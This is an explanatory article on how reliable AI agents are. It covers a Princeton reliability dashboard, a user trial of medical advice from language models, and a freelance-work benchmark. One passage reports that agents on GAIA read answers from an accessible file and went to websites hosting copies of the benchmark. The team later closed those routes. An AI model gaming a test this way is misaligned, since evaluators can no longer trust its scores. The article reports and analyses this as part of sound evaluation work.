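Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on a task they had completed in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading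 can lead an agent to run a different search.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but was still close to chance for most models. It did not improve on GAIA. Newer agents are better at estimating how often they succeed, but not much better at identifying the tasks they failed.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives scores for each agent. These are four of the 15.

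| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Middling accuracy | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The most accurate agent's confidence is nearly useless for choosing which results to check. The least accurate agent is more consistent than the agent with middling accuracy, mainly because it fails so often.

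### How far to trust the measurements

The benchmarks are small. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of up to 15 points, even with five runs of each task. Each benchmark was also run with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same team, reports that changing the scaffold drastically improved Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench, another test for agents.

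The test made 20% of tool calls fail, but few of these failures reached the agents. According to the published outline of the program, it retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). This may partly explain why nearly every agent scored close to 1.

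With only five runs, the estimate of outcome consistency is slightly too high on average. Agent B's true value is 0.64, but five runs would give 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeds half the time at random would get 0.20 instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula gave scores that were too low, because it assigned 0 to any task whose runs did not all end the same way. The team corrected it after readers noticed the problem.

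The dashboard also lists ways agents could get GAIA's answers. A file in a folder the agent could open contained the correct answer, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team closed these routes for the final version and added newer models, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The general pattern stayed the same, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The dashboard has no results for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

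### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because no agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. They accept the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, but only for an agent that always succeeds, which is perfectly consistent and can truthfully give 100% confidence every time. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B do.

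The objection is stronger than that reply implies. An agent with accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Predictability also tends to rise with accuracy, because an agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%. The six agents with the highest overall reliability on the dashboard are also the six most accurate.

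The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how improvement is measured. Between the least and most accurate agents, accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. But reliability started much closer to its maximum. The failure rate fell by three quarters, and the shortfall in reliability fell by about half. Reliability still improved less, but the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

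However, higher accuracy does not guarantee discrimination, as the most accurate agent shows. The accuracy a job requires also depends on how many tasks in a row must succeed. An agent with 99% accuracy per task has a 92% chance of completing eight independent tasks in a row, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators state whether a person will review the agent's work. An agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant but unfit to issue refunds on its own.

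### A trial of medical advice

Even a model that answers well alone may not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined having the problem at home. They then named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they liked. Most of those in the last group used a web search or what they already knew.

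| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Participants without a model did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and about 43% of all choices were right.

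The table shows that a model given the full description nearly always found a relevant condition. Part of the loss occurred because people often left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message was incomplete. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39% correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

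Wording mattered here too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests did not predict this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using the models scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. When language models played the patients in place of the participants, they scored better than the real people had, and their scores correlated only weakly with the real people's scores.

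The participants were not ill, and people with a real headache may describe it more fully than people who have only read about one. The three models are also old now, and a newer one might prompt users for the missing details. That would address one cause of the failures, but only another trial with people could show whether the advice then helps.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index also resembles real use more closely, because it gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent scored 2.5%, at a time when leading models already did very well on many exams. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and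 Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

With a rise that fast, a gap between exam scores and practical work can close within a year or so, and results from older models, including those in the medical trial, soon go out of date. But 41.3% is again an average over projects, so a client can't tell from it which kinds of project the agent does well, whether a second attempt would turn out the same, or whether the agent's confidence could be used to identify the failures. Without that information, the client has to check every project, including the four in ten that needed no correction.
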